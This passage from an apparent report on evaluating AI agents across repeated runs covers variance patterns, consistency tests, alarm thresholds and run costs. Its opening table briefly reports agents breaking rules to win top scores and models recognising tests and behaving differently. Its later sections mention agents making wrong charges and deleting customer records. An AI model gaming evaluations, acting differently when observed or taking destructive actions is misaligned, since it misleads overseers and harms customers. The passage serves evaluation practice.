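| Mixed results on a high-stakes task | Compare a good run with a bad one, and work out what the bad one would have done to a real user | Some evidence: disagreement signals error on factual questions, with many false alarms |
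| One extreme score | Read the work for broken rules before using it | Evidence: rule-breaking runs took the top seven places in the flight study |
| Two clusters of outcomes | See whether time of day, tool errors or memory limits separate the clusters | Judgement |
| Failure in every run | Test the task and the grader with a solution known to be correct | Evidence: faulty tasks and answer keys turned up in several benchmarks |
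| Greater spread after an update | Run the old version again now, next to the new one | Judgement |
| Good behaviour in every run of an obvious test | Repeat the test in a setting that looks like real use | Evidence that models recognise tests; judgement that this one changed its behaviour |

For the first pattern, the severity of the bad runs matters more than their number. When researchers at Princeton University used a language model to audit the transcripts of customer-service agents, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a success rate would not have shown.

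Outcomes that fall into two clusters suggest that some unidentified factor determines which cluster a run ends up in. If an agent scores 0.1 in half its runs and 0.7 in the other half, its average of 0.4 describes none of them. The factor could be a service that fails at busy times, or an early choice by the agent that either works or doesn't. Evaluators can look for the cause only if they logged the conditions of each run.

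After an update, rerunning the old version helps separate a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings. If the old version has become erratic too, the update is probably not the cause. The International Network warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for example by storing its weights at lower precision, and that averages may not reveal this. With pass/fail results, a change in the success rate may fully explain a change in the spread.

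A formal test can help when the results are trajectories instead of scores. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, developed one to check whether an agent acts differently when the wording of a task changes, and it could also compare two versions of an agent. The method scores how similar each pair of trajectories is, from 0 to 1, and calculates

$$D = \bar k_{\text{old,old}} + \bar k_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}}$$

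where each $\bar k$ is the average similarity between pairs of runs from the versions named. If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero. But D also rises if the new version uses a different method with perfect regularity. To find out whether the spread has grown, the evaluator should compare the first two terms with each other.

Raj and colleagues also propose a less useful test, which checks whether an agent is perfectly consistent. Perfect consistency means that every pair of outputs matches, so a single mismatch is enough to disprove it.

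### How sensitive the alarm should be

An investigation is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If a pattern has a probability q of reflecting a real fault, finding that fault would prevent a loss L, and the investigation costs C, the rule is to investigate when

$$q > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose reading the relevant trajectories costs $300. If the fault could lead to $30,000 in wrong payments, investigating is worthwhile when the probability that the fault is real is above 1%. If it could only cause $600 worth of badly formatted reports, the probability has to be above 50%.

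Alarms can be worth investigating even if most are false. Suppose one update in 50 damages an agent, and a check catches 90% of the damaging updates but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 16% of its alarms will be real. That is enough to justify an investigation when the risk is wrong payments, where the threshold is 1%, but not when it is bad formatting, where the threshold is 50%.

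An evaluator who tests each of 500 tasks for a change at the 5% significance level should expect up to 25 false alarms if nothing has changed. For minor faults, a stricter level or a single test of the whole benchmark makes more sense. But one case of irreversible harm is enough to investigate. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 100, somebody should read that run without waiting for statistical significance.

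### Whether repeated runs cost too much

The most common objection to making this many runs is the expense. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours on the two models they ran themselves, or about 44 hours for each pass through the 500 tasks. At that rate, nine passes for each of two agents would take about 790 hours, and 36 passes for each would take about 3,150. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a real burden for university groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run.

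That argument is strongest when the decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise, it is often better to make fewer runs. A large difference shows up in a few runs, and a difference that takes 113 runs to detect may not be worth finding. Differences can also shrink on new data. In the flight-delay study, the larger model's average lead fell from 0.87 run-to-run standard deviations on the 2006 flights to 0.44 on the 2007 flights. An evaluator who can't make enough runs can still publish a wide interval and decline to rank the agents.

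Doing the runs in batches saves money when the answer is clear early, but the evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If there is no real difference, an evaluator who tests the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. Stricter thresholds at the early checks bring the rate back to 5%.

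Testing for rare harms in long tasks can cost too much. At $50 a run, the 3,000 harm-free runs needed to rule out a 1-in-1,000 harm would cost $150,000, and the result would apply only to tasks like those tested. A company that can't afford this can require the agent to get a person's approval before it deletes anything, which limits the damage whatever the true rate of harm is.
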